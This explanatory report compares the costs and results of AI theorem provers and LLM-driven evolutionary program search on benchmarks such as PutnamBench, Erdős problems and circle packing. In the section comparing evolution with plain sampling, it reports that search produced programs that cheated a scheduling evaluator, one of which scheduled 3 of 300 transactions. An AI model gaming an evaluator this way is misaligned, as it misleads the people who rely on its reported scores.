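ByteDance's provers also moved toward reasoning in ordinary language. The first version, in *Seed-Prover* (2025), had light, medium and heavy settings. The light setting proved 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems. At the 2025 IMO, the medium setting proved one problem, but three others needed the heavy setting.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor with three models. One writes a proof in ordinary language, and another turns it into a Lean outline with at least three unproved lemmas. The third tries to prove or disprove each lemma, with access to Lean, a search tool for Mathlib, and Python. If the third model can't prove a lemma, the system breaks that lemma down in the same way. If it disproves one, the system revises the outline. The system saves every lemma that Lean accepts, so a later failure does not lose earlier work.

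The developers report their budgets in days on an H20, an Nvidia chip:

| System and test | Budget per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover (medium), PutnamBench | 18 H20-days | 50.4% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, PutnamBench | 10 H20-days | 87.9% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, FATE-X | 10 H20-days | 33% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, IMO 2025 | 20 H20-days | 5 of 6 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, Putnam 2025 | up to 40 H20-days | 11 of 12 |

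*Beyond the Library* uses a rate of $0.70 an hour, at which 10 H20-days cost about $168. At that rate, one PutnamBench proof costs about $191 including failures, compared with about $600 for the earlier version. A proof on FATE-X, the doctoral-level algebra set, costs about $509. The outside estimate of $300 per problem implies $1.25 an hour for the same chip-days, which would raise all these costs by almost 80%.

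A budget in chip-days also gives little indication of waiting time. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved its 11 problems from the 2025 Putnam within nine hours, and using 40 H20-days in nine hours takes more than 100 chips running at once. On PutnamBench, it found most of its proofs in the first few hours, but some as late as the 53rd hour. The number of problems solved rose in proportion to the logarithm of the compute.

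ByteDance also reports that its Lean model used less compute per attempt as reinforcement learning progressed. The average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000 and from about 15 tool calls to 10, while accuracy on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The main text doesn't give the training cost, so outsiders can't calculate how many proofs it would take to recover it.

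Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 15 problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its developers call these problems relatively simple and say their systems are still some distance from helping with frontier research problems.

### Aristotle and Numina-Lean-Agent

Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, keeps AlphaProof's step-by-step search but uses a much larger model, with over 200 billion parameters. *Aristotle* (2025) explains that the system first writes an informal proof, divides it into lemmas and translates those into Lean. It then searches for proofs of the lemmas and of the theorem itself. If the theorem remains unproved, the system revises its list of lemmas, keeping those it has proved.

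Like AlphaProof, Aristotle also trains while working on a problem, but it learns from its own attempts at the theorem and its lemmas rather than from generated variants. Harmonic reports that this training let Aristotle solve problems that the unmodified model could not solve with the same search budget. Keeping the search budget fixed makes this a fairer test of learning than AlphaProof's, although the retraining took extra compute. Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, with many copies running in parallel. The paper's main text does not report chip-hours, tokens or dollars for any of this work.

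Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam without a specially trained prover, by giving Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model, tools for working with Lean. The hardest problem probably cost about $1,000. *Beyond the Library* reports that figure, and a running time of up to 34 hours, for a coding agent with access to Lean that solved the whole contest. It credits the result to Pozo and colleagues, but the description fits Numina-Lean-Agent better. Ganguly and colleagues also list a perfect score on that contest for Numina and no result for the Pozo team's prover.

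### How far the figures can be compared

The table compares results on PutnamBench, except in the AlphaProof row, which is for AlphaProof's own set of Putnam problems. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports AlphaProof's overall score on that set as 56.1%.

| Prover | Compute per problem | Dollars per problem | Source of the dollar figure | Dollars per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 500 TPU-days | $26,182 | DeepMind's 2026 rate, applied to earlier runs | $46,700 |
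| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 attempts | $18 | Outside estimate | $262 |
| Hilbert | 24.4 million tokens (successes only) | not available | Outside estimates | $39 to $244, without failures |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 H20-days | $168 to $300 | Outside estimates | $191 to $341 |

The developers supplied the compute figures for these runs but not the dollar amounts, which depend on the assumed rental rate. Cost differences of less than a factor of two therefore mean little, since the choice of rate alone can account for them. No plausible rate would explain AlphaProof's much higher cost, but that figure comes from the largest budget DeepMind tried, which was a test of how far the method could go.

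Attempt counts are a poor way to compare the compute these provers use, because an attempt means different things for different systems. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an attempt is a single written proof. For the Lean model in Seed-Prover 1.5, it is a session of up to 64,000 tokens and 28 tool calls, and the full system runs many such sessions on the lemmas of a single theorem. AlphaProof's search does not divide naturally into attempts.

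Training costs would change the ranking only for teams that solve few problems. Training AlphaProof took as much compute as it uses on 360 problems at 500 TPU-days each. Spread over those 360 problems, the training cost adds about $26,000 to each, but over a million problems it would add about $9.

### After general models overtook them

General-purpose models now do better for far less money. In 2026, Ganguly and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has no special training in theorem proving, on PutnamBench. It proved 670 of the 672 problems at $0.17 each, failures included, or roughly a thousandth of the lower estimate for Seed-Prover 1.5. It also proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam at $0.32 each. Part of the gap may come from exposure to published solutions, because those for the 2025 contest were public by then, whereas Seed-Prover 1.5 attempted the problems soon after the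 contest. Exposure is unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference, because the older PutnamBench problems were public for both systems.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof alone, in its tree-search mode, on nine open Erdős problems that DeepMind's newer system, AlphaProof Nexus, had solved. AlphaProof solved none of them, while a simple loop between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean solved all nine. The team did not report a run with test-time reinforcement learning, which is AlphaProof's strongest mode. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus can call AlphaProof as a tool. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that newer general models without that tool resolved more than twice as many conjectures about integer sequences as the full version did, at a similar cost.

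Specialized provers can still be useful for writing proofs in Lean once another system has found them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems and Aristotle formalized them. Kripner and Straka do not accept that search with small trained models is obsolete. They point out that nobody has compared it with large general models at equal compute, and that only a few companies had the software to make that comparison until they released NanoProof.

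## Provers compared at equal cost

Developers who announce a better prover have often changed the model, the harness and the budget at once, so their results can't show which change helped. A fairer test keeps the model fixed and compares harnesses at similar spending. In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues at Meta published many such tests of their harness, h1. They tested whether a capable model needs the planning and division of labor that other developers build into a harness, or whether a simple loop with a larger budget works as well. On competition problems, the simple loop usually did as well or better for less money. There is less evidence on research problems, and elaborate systems still did better in a few cases.

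### The h1 loop

In h1, the model edits a few lines of a Lean file at a time, and Lean compiles the file after every edit. The model submits the file when the proof appears complete or after a set number of turns, such as 50. A separate validator compares the file with the original statement and also accepts a proof that the statement is false. If the validator rejects the file, the model continues from the current version, with a summary in place of the old conversation. The cycle repeats until the validator accepts a file or the attempt reaches its budget cap.

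This cycle doesn't require the model to plan or split the proof into lemmas, although it may choose to. The instructions tell the model not to give up because a problem is open, and tell the summarizer not to pass on the opinion that this is a reason to give up. On six open Erdős problems, one attempt with the full instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, with each attempt capped at $150.

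### Counting the failures

Since an attempt in h1 can go on indefinitely, its success rate depends on the cap. Moalla and colleagues therefore plot the number of problems solved against the money spent. For a cap of *B* dollars, they count the problems solved before spending reached *B*. If problem *i* cost *c*ᵢ in total, the average cost over all *n* problems is

(1/*n*) × Σ min(*c*ᵢ, *B*).

Suppose a run solves one problem for $1 and another for $10, and gives up on a third after $40. With a cap of $5 per problem, it would have solved one problem at an average cost of (1 + 5 + 5)/3 = $3.67 per problem attempted. With a $20 cap, it would have solved two at an average of (1 + 10 + 20)/3 = $10.33. A single run therefore gives the whole curve of problems solved against average cost, with every failure counted at its full cost up to the cap.

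The curve also gives the price of each additional solution. These figures are for h1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 672 problems of PutnamBench:

| Problems solved | Average cost per problem tried | Price of each additional solution |
|---|---|---|
| 588 | $5.28 | $6 |
| 642 | $6.63 | $17 |
| 670 | $9.17 | $61 |
| 672 | $17.86 | $2,920 |

The team made eight further attempts at each of the last two problems. PutnamBench's maintainers had by then corrected the statement of one of them, and seven of the eight attempts at that problem succeeded. Only one of the eight attempts at the other problem succeeded.

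### Goedel-Architect's blueprints

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover in which a model first writes a blueprint, a Lean file of definitions and unproved lemmas that lead up to the theorem. For each lemma, the blueprint lists the other lemmas the proof may use. Prover agents then work on the lemmas in parallel, and each agent sees only its own lemma and the ones on its list. An agent that fails has to report why. It may have proved the lemma false, or it may think the lemma is true but too hard and suggest smaller steps. Another model call then revises the whole blueprint, keeping the lemmas already proved. On PutnamBench, the prover could make up to 16 revisions.

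False lemmas turned up in 292 of the 672 problems. One blueprint included the lemma that doubling a number adds a zero at the end of its list of binary digits. Mathlib lists the least significant digit first, so the zero belongs at the front, and the prover disproved the lemma using 5 as a counterexample. The next revision corrected that lemma and the ones that depended on it.

One run over PutnamBench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap open model, cost $294 and solved 508 problems. Solved problems cost 21 cents on average and unsolved ones $1.14, so the 164 failures accounted for nearly two-thirds of the cost.

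Chung and colleagues contrast this with Hilbert, the earlier pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Based on the tokens used in Hilbert's successful proofs, they estimate the cost of one run at about $163,000 in a table and "close to $170,000" in the text. Hilbert's best published score took up to 1,840 attempts per problem, and its developers did not track the compute for that run.

Token prices explain much of the gap. The $163,000 is $244 per problem, or $10 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost at most $0.28 per million at the rates Moalla and colleagues use, which would reduce the $244 to about $7, still roughly 15 times Goedel-Architect's 44 cents. The remaining difference reflects a mix of caching, accounting and design. Design also affects the success rate. When Chung and colleagues ran Hilbert's method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the easier benchmark MiniF2F, it solved 83.6% of the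 problems, compared with 99.2% for Goedel-Architect.

A further effort allowed four attempts per problem and started some blueprints from a proof in ordinary language. It raised the total to 597 solved problems and cost $985.67. The 89 additional solutions therefore cost an average of about $11 each, or about $8 if that sum includes the first run.

### Blueprints against the simple loop

The h1 team ran the same model through their own loop and compared the results on PutnamBench. The table also includes two provers that solved all or nearly all of the benchmark.

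| Prover | Model | Solved | Per problem tried | Per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, one attempt | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 508 | $0.44 | $0.58 |
| h1, low cap | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 508 | $0.46 | $0.61 |
| Goedel-Architect, four attempts | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 597 | $1.47 | $1.65 |
| h1, full budget | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 598 | $1.08 | $1.21 |
| Humanfia | GPT-5.5 | 670 | $44.60 | $44.73 |
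| h1 | GPT-5.5 | 670 | $9.17 | $9.20 |
| Aleph Prover | not stated | 672 | about $74 | about $74 |
| h1, with retries | GPT-5.5 | 672 | $17.86 | $17.86 |

At the lower budget, h1 and Goedel-Architect cost almost the same. At the higher one, h1 was 27% cheaper, but that margin is uncertain. Meta ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on its own machines without recording how much input came from the cache, so the team inferred the amount from repeated text. The team also did not know which token prices Goedel-Architect's figure used. The comparison still shows that a blueprint was not necessary for this level of performance, even though Goedel-Architect also used a larger model for some of its informal proofs.

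Chung and colleagues had reason to think the blueprint helped, because on a sample of 200 problems their simple agent solved 54.5% in up to 32 attempts per problem, while Goedel-Architect solved 76%. But with the same model, h1 solved 89% of the full benchmark in one attempt per problem. The simple agent was a weak baseline, so the comparison overstated the blueprint's value.

Humanfia is also a simple loop, but it cost nearly five times as much as h1 with the same model. It checks proofs through shell commands and starts a new conversation each round, keeping only the proof file and a reviewer's comments. Aleph Prover is a commercial system from Logical Intelligence, which has not published its design in detail. Its cost excludes attempts made before faulty statements were corrected, so the total cost was higher. Logical Intelligence had earlier reported $23 per solved problem when Aleph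 had solved 500, and $68 when it had solved 668.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 90 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, the doctoral-level algebra set, at $38 per problem. Moalla and colleagues also tested it on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled, and it proved 78. An unpublished Google DeepMind agent had solved 66 of the same 100 with a cap of $100 per problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably the model behind that agent, h1 also solved 66, with a cap of $25.

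### What made the loop cheap

A simple loop can also be wasteful. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a minimal prover, AxProverBase, by adding one part at a time. Compiler feedback helped most, followed by notes on earlier failures, and library search helped least. Without feedback, repeated attempts helped mainly on the easier problems. The finished prover, using Claude Opus 4.5, solved 54.7% of PutnamBench at $12.60 per problem.

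Moalla and colleagues ran AxProverBase and h1 with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 PutnamBench problems with a cap of $20 each. AxProverBase solved 18. The h1 harness solved the same 18 and 51 more. On those 51, the two used tokens very differently:

| Average per problem | AxProverBase | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 4.24 million | 23.13 million |
| Share of input read from cache | 0.04% | 78.8% |
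| Output tokens | 5.97 million | 0.63 million |
| Cost at list prices | about $20 | about $5 |

AxProverBase writes out the complete proof again after each round of feedback, and output tokens are the most expensive. In h1, the model edits a few lines and rereads a long conversation, most of which the provider has cached. h1 used over five times as much input as AxProverBase but cost about a quarter as much.

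AxProverBase spent some of its budget on import errors that can't occur in h1, where the working file already loads all of Mathlib. With Gemini 3 Flash, 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped because they tried to import a library file that did not exist. On one problem from the 1972 Putnam, AxProverBase used up its $20 on 287 compilations, of which 175 failed on bad imports and 84 on syntax. The same model in h1 solved the problem for 15 cents, with 20 edits and one submission.

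Such errors also depend on the model. With Opus 4.5, bad imports caused only 0.6% of AxProverBase's failed compilations, and Opus did better than Gemini 3 Flash in that harness. But in h1, at the same $20 cap, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 problems and Opus solved 61. A comparison of models in one harness may therefore not hold in another.

Library search was more useful in h1 than in AxProverBase, because h1's model can search repeatedly and act on each result. Without any search or testing tools, h1 solved 49 of the 100 PutnamBench problems and 49 in FATE-X. With all the tools, it solved 69 and 63. Adding any one search tool recovered most of the difference, and removing any one tool from the full set reduced the number solved by at most four.

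Caching makes long conversations cheap, but models work less well in them. The team varied the number of turns between resets, which are the points where a summary replaces the conversation:

| Turns between resets | PutnamBench sample, Gemini 3 Flash | FATE-X, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 solved | 39 solved |
| 10 | 72 solved | 65 solved |
| 200 | 60 solved | 52 solved |

Resetting every 10 turns and every 50 turns gave similar results. Resetting after every turn roughly doubled the cost per solved problem compared with every 10 turns, because almost none of the input could come from the cache. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the summaries reduced h1's cost of solving 554 PutnamBench problems from $1.96 to $0.69 per problem.

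More reasoning before each action also lowered the total cost. On the PutnamBench sample, Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort solved 89 problems at an average of $20.63 per problem tried. With high effort, it solved 99 at $5.34. Each turn used more reasoning tokens, but the model needed far fewer compilations.

Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, solved 63 FATE-X problems with its own tools and 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools. The same model solved 83 in h1. When a proof was rejected, Claude Code could stop or resubmit it unchanged, and it did the latter 170 times on one problem. After a rejection, h1 starts another round with the rejection message and a summary.

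### One long attempt or several

The theory of repeated attempts leaves open whether a team should buy one long search or several short ones. Moalla and colleagues measured this on six open Erdős problems, with 16 h1 attempts at each. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to match Google DeepMind's published results for AlphaProof Nexus, which has a simple version and a full version that evolves proof sketches. The table covers the five problems that all three systems solved at least once:

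| System | Attempts per search | Success rate | Average cost of a successful search |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 82.5% | $121 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, simple version | 3 | 75.4% | $191 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full version | 1 | 76% | $317 |

The costs exclude searches that found no proof. Including them, h1 cost an average of $138 per search, or about $167 per proof. We can't make the same correction for AlphaProof Nexus because DeepMind did not publish the cost of its failed searches. The $317 also omits the compute used by AlphaProof, which the full version calls as a tool, so the gap in cost is probably larger.

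The gap in success rates is less certain. The full version succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts (76%) and h1 in 66 of 80 (82.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the sixth problem is included, the full version has the higher rate, at 71.7% to h1's 68.8%.

For h1, whose full cost the team could measure, one long attempt was cheaper than three parallel attempts that stopped at the first proof. One attempt reached 82.5% at $138 per search, while three attempts needed $202 to match it. During a long attempt, h1 can abandon one approach and begin another, so the attempt already includes some of the fresh starts that repetition provides.

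Repetition was better for reaching very high success rates. On the problem Erdős 152, six parallel attempts reached a 94.2% success rate at an average cost of $535. Repetition can also be cheaper when the time to a proof varies widely. In an example from the paper, an attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding at $1 and a 10% chance of succeeding at $100, and otherwise fails at $100. A single attempt costs $20.80 on average and succeeds 90% of the time. Two parallel attempts cost an average of $9.92 in total and succeed 99% of the time, because one usually succeeds early and both then stop. A team facing a new open problem does not know these probabilities, so it can't choose the best split in advance.

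### Where structure helped

The sixth Erdős problem, number 125, is one of two cases across 707 problems in which a structured harness succeeded and h1 failed with the same model. The full AlphaProof Nexus proved it in half of its attempts. All 16 h1 attempts ended in Lean timeouts from which the harness could not recover, so h1's connection to Lean may have caused the failures. However, the simple version of AlphaProof Nexus succeeded in only one of ten attempts, which suggests that the full version's extra components helped.

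The other case is MerLean, which Li, Zhu and Ren (2026) describe in *MerLean-Prover*. It has separate agents for planning, checking and writing Lean, and a recursive loop that revises the proof plan after failures. They tested it on FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. With Opus 4.7, MerLean proved ten and h1 proved nine. MerLean's successful proofs cost $118 on average, compared with $44 for h1.

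MerLean's lead of one theorem came from a result in group theory, which it proved in 3 hours and 12 minutes by breaking it into 32 parts. Eleven h1 attempts at the same theorem with the same model failed after a combined $6,000 and 255 hours. Without those repeated failures, a lead of one theorem would normally mean little, because h1's total varies between runs. Four runs with the earlier Opus 4.6 proved 7, 6, 8 and 6 theorems. MerLean's advantage disappeared when h1 used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and proved the group theory result and 13 other theorems.

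LEVER, the cost-guided prover described by Jain and colleagues, provides the best evidence that structure can save money. They compared it with an agent from NearAI that keeps the whole proof in one conversation. Both used the same model on 80 PutnamBench problems, with a cap of $3 per problem. LEVER solved 77 problems at an average of $0.95 per problem tried, and NearAI's agent solved 64 at $1.44, so LEVER cost 34% less per problem tried. The difference per solved problem was larger, at $0.99 against $1.80.

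Two choices in the experiment favor LEVER. The problems came from a list ranked by how much NearAI's agent had spent on them in an earlier run, so the sample may include problems that were unusually hard for that agent in particular. The comparison also prices both systems as if they read 90% of their input from the cache. NearAI's agent reused more cached input than LEVER did, and at actual prices the saving falls to 16%.

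Most of LEVER's saving came from shorter conversations. LEVER can also reject a plan whose lemmas look too expensive, but Jain and colleagues say this rarely happened. LEVER read 17.9 million input tokens per problem, which cost about $0.51 at the prices in the experiment, while NearAI's agent read 42 million, which cost about $1.19. h1 also keeps its conversations short, using regular resets and no plan. Neither paper compares LEVER with h1, so it is unclear how much of the saving would remain against a simple loop that resets its context.

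Elaborate harnesses may also finish sooner. Numina-Lean-Agent solved the 2025 Putnam in 65 hours, added up over the 12 problems, while h1 with GPT-5.2 took 161. Faster models may explain part of the difference, since Numina-Lean-Agent used three different ones. A harness that divides a proof into lemmas can also work on them in parallel, while h1 works on one thing at a time.

### Problems the models may have seen

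Even when both harnesses use the same model, solutions in its training data can distort the comparison. A model that has memorized a solution needs less help with planning, so a simple loop could look as good as a structured one.

Moalla and colleagues could not measure this effect, but where possible they used models older than the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 in h1 solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam for $565. The hardest cost $81.52, whereas Numina-Lean-Agent's developers had switched to a special workflow with a $1,000 budget for that problem. Opus 4.5, which came out before the contest, solved only seven in h1, at a total cost of $1,429. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in both h1 and Humanfia, at about $8 and $21 per problem, respectively.

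Goedel-Architect did worse on new problems. Chung and colleagues tried it on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which was held after every model they used had been trained. It solved three of the six problems, each time starting from an informal proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro. On nine older problems, it had also failed in 4 to 12 runs without an informal proof and succeeded when given one. The more expensive model supplied the idea for the proof that Goedel-Architect had lacked on those problems.

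## What program search costs

A program search, unlike a proof search, ends with the best score found before the money runs out. The cost of "one solved problem" is therefore harder to define, because a team may match an old record for a few dollars and then spend hundreds more improving the eighth decimal place. For one small geometry problem, developers have reported using anywhere from about 150 candidate programs to more than 300,000. In tests at equal cost, revising good programs often improved results enough to justify the expense, but the complex systems built around the revisions mostly did not.

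### The evolutionary loop

The geometry problem is to place 26 circles of any sizes inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sum was 2.6340 until 2025, when Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how the system works. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator. For the circles, the evaluator runs a program, reads off 26 centers and radii, checks that every circle fits and that no two overlap, and adds up the radii. The system then repeats four steps:

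1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It sends these programs and their scores to a language model and asks for a change to the parent.
3. It applies the change and runs the evaluator on the new program.
4. It stores the new program with its score.

The starting program might place equal circles on a grid. A later program might start from a spiral, adjust the circles with a standard numerical optimizer, and perturb the arrangement whenever progress stops. If the system always chose the best program as the parent, it could get stuck on one approach. AlphaEvolve therefore divides its database into separately evolving groups, called islands, and keeps weaker programs that work in unusual ways.

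Most of these programs search for an arrangement instead of writing one down directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to a language model can then lead to a search that tries millions of arrangements using little compute.

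If a run generates *N* candidates, and each costs *g* dollars to generate and *e* dollars to evaluate, then

total cost = *N* × (*g* + *e*).

A run of ShinkaEvolve, an open system modeled on AlphaEvolve, cost about $12 for 150 candidates, or 8 cents each. The best program it found takes about 75 seconds to run. If every candidate took that long and a processor core rented for 4 cents an hour, evaluation would add about 12 cents to the cost of the run. The formula leaves out failed runs and the work of writing the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours to prepare a typical problem.

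### From millions of samples to thousands

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was the first well-known system of this kind. It evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. Larger models did not help. Its best-known result was a record-sized cap set, a set of points with no three in a line on a grid where each coordinate takes three values. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. At that rate, a team needs 35 runs on average to get one success.

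AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. The cost fell less than the sample count because each sample comes from a stronger, more expensive model and the prompts are longer. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) describe the budget for these runs as unknown but probably much higher than the $20 per problem they spent themselves.

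In a follow-up study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues looked more closely at what determines compute use. Many of their tests used an autocorrelation inequality, a problem in analysis where the program looks for a function that makes a certain ratio small. They varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20, averaging results across 100 runs with 2 threads and 10 runs with 20. With 20 threads, AlphaEvolve beat the published bound much sooner but made more model calls in total. The threads share their best constructions, but many work simultaneously on ideas that a slower search would already have dropped.

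The team also compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if its calls were of similar length, it cost between a fifteenth and an eighth as much for the same result. The cheapest way to beat the published bound cost "a few USD". These savings don't carry over to harder problems. On Nikodym sets, a problem about lines in finite grids, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that mixed in some calls to a cheap model sometimes did better than runs that used only an expensive one, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions were more varied.

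### Cheaper candidates and more of them

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) is designed to find good programs with fewer candidates. It favors parents that score well and have few descendants, and filters out near-copies before evaluating them. It also shifts its calls toward whichever language models have produced the largest improvements. On the circle problem, it beat AlphaEvolve's score in fewer than 150 evaluations.

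Some of that efficiency came from the prompt, which told the model the best known result and suggested a suitable optimization library. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve with this prompt, it found the same bound in all three runs, compared with one run in three when the prompt contained minimal expert knowledge. Three runs are too few to measure a success rate, but if a hint triples the chance of success, it cuts the expected cost of finding the bound to a third. The cost of model calls also doesn't include the expertise needed to write the hint.

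*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead generates large numbers of candidate programs with small open models. Each step produces 512 programs in one batch, which uses the chips far more efficiently than separate requests do. In a speed test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ThetaEvolve produced 204,800 programs in 5.4 hours on four GPUs. OpenEvolve, an open copy of AlphaEvolve, took 63.6 hours to produce the same number.

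At an assumed rental rate of 50 cents per GPU-hour, the faster run costs about $11, so 204,800 candidates can cost about as much as ShinkaEvolve's 150. The number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to both the cost and the result. Even with 307,200 candidates, the 1.5-billion-parameter model without training averaged only 2.10 on circle packing. ThetaEvolve's record came from an 8-billion-parameter model.

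*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes another low-cost method. It draws 512 edits of the current best program, keeps the best one, and repeats, without keeping a database or trying to preserve variety. On the circle problem, this took 14 rounds and just over four and a half hours on eight H100 chips, or $109 at the $3 per chip-hour used above for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

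| System | Candidates | Cost of the run | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | unknown | unknown | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 150 | about $12 | 2.63598283 |
| ThetaEvolve (8 billion parameters) | 33,280 to 51,200 | not available | 2.63598308 |
| Hill Sampling | 7,168 | about $109 | 2.63598308 |

Hill Sampling has the best result in this table, by less than a hundred-millionth. Each of the two costs covers a single successful run and excludes the other seeds and settings that Beck and colleagues ran.

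### Training the model during the search

During an AlphaEvolve run, only the database changes, not the model. ThetaEvolve can also update the model's parameters as it searches, using the evaluator's score as the reward. With the small model, the average result on the circles was 2.10 after 600 steps without training and 2.35 after 200 steps with it. With the larger model, which was already close to the record, training raised the average by 0.00003. These comparisons are in steps, and a training step takes more compute than one that only generates programs.

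*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a similar system, TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single target problem. The paper reports better results than ThetaEvolve with the same model and compute budget. TTT-Discover can cost hundreds of dollars per problem. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) puts the cost of running it with a 120-billion-parameter model on a shape-packing task at $283. That paper's own method trains only a small model, which generates strategies for the large one to carry out. On the same task, this method cost $120 and scored 83.19, compared with 83.72 for TTT-Discover.

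A training run can also use its compute on very few attempts. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes runs of 384 attempts. Each run took about 32 hours on a single GPU, or five minutes per attempt. On the circle problem, the paper's method matched TTT-Discover's published result about halfway through the run.

Other results suggest that the training may be unnecessary. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) replaced weight updates with a written memory that improves during the search. The method used 83% to 85% less computation than TTT-Discover and scored higher. Beck and colleagues tested evolution strategies, a different kind of training that makes random changes to the model's weights and shifts the weights toward the changes that score well. It raised the average score on the circles but lowered the best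 one. Discovery depends on the single best program, and training that rewards reliable answers can make unusually good ones less likely. TTT-Discover puts extra weight on the best results, so this finding is not direct evidence against it.

### How much runs differ

Most published scores are the best of an unstated number of runs, as Xing and colleagues point out. To see how much this matters, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search methods 40 times each on five tasks, using the same inexpensive model, gpt-5-mini. Each run generated 200 candidates. These are the results for the 26 circles:

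| Method | Average result of one run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 2.6141 | 2.6360 |
| AdaEvolve | 2.6137 | 2.6358 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.5472 | 2.6234 |

On average, a single run of any method fell short of 2.6340, the record before AlphaEvolve, but the best of 40 runs beat it with two of the methods. A second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 runs of one method on one task used 194 million tokens on average, or almost 5 million per run. A developer who published the best of 40 runs but reported the price of only one would understate the cost by a factor of 40.

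The number of runs also affects which method looks best. On the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points so that no three form a very small triangle, AdaEvolve led after one run, but EvoX led after 40. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that, because of this variation, it takes a lot of compute to check whether an apparent improvement is real.

Some of the variation comes from runs that stall. Xing and colleagues gave small open models 512 calls each, all on a single line of revisions. On the circles, ten runs with an 8-billion-parameter model all reached high scores, but on two other geometry problems several runs stopped improving early. The team then split the 512 calls among ten lines of revisions and gave more calls to the promising ones. On the Heilbronn problem, this raised the average score from 0.68 to 0.87, where 1 is the best published result. The 0.87 average has a standard error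 of 0.17, so the gain is far from certain.

*Relay, Don't Route* (2026) found that most improvement comes early in a run, which is a reason to abandon a stalled run rather than generate another few hundred candidates.

### Does evolution beat plain sampling?

The main alternative to evolution is repeated sampling, in which developers ask the model for many independent programs and keep the best. Developers usually give both methods the same number of candidates, but an evolved candidate costs more because its prompt includes the parent program and part of the database, while the prompt for an independent sample includes only the problem. Oved and colleagues measured 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per evolved candidate and 4,000 to 6,000 per independent sample. At equal cost, sampling should get about six times as many attempts.

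Oved and colleagues replayed their 600 runs with equal token budgets. Evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. On the Heilbronn problem, it still led by 23% to 28% with all three methods. They conclude that evolution's advantage is often an accounting artifact, but their table supports this less than their abstract suggests. Switching from equal numbers of candidates to equal numbers of tokens lowered the average lead only from 9% to 7%. The largest correction was on a scheduling task, where evolution seemed to beat sampling by a factor of five. The evaluator had accepted a winning program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. When the team excluded programs that cheated, the lead fell to 2%.

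In mathematics, a lead of a few percent may also decide whether a method breaks a record. Evolution led sampling by 1% to 4% on circle packing, where AlphaEvolve broke the previous record by 0.07%. Since no method gets beyond about 2.636, a 4% lead means that sampling reached at most about 2.55, well short of the old record. The budgets also favored sampling, because they ended at the size of the sampling pool, while evolution was still improving.

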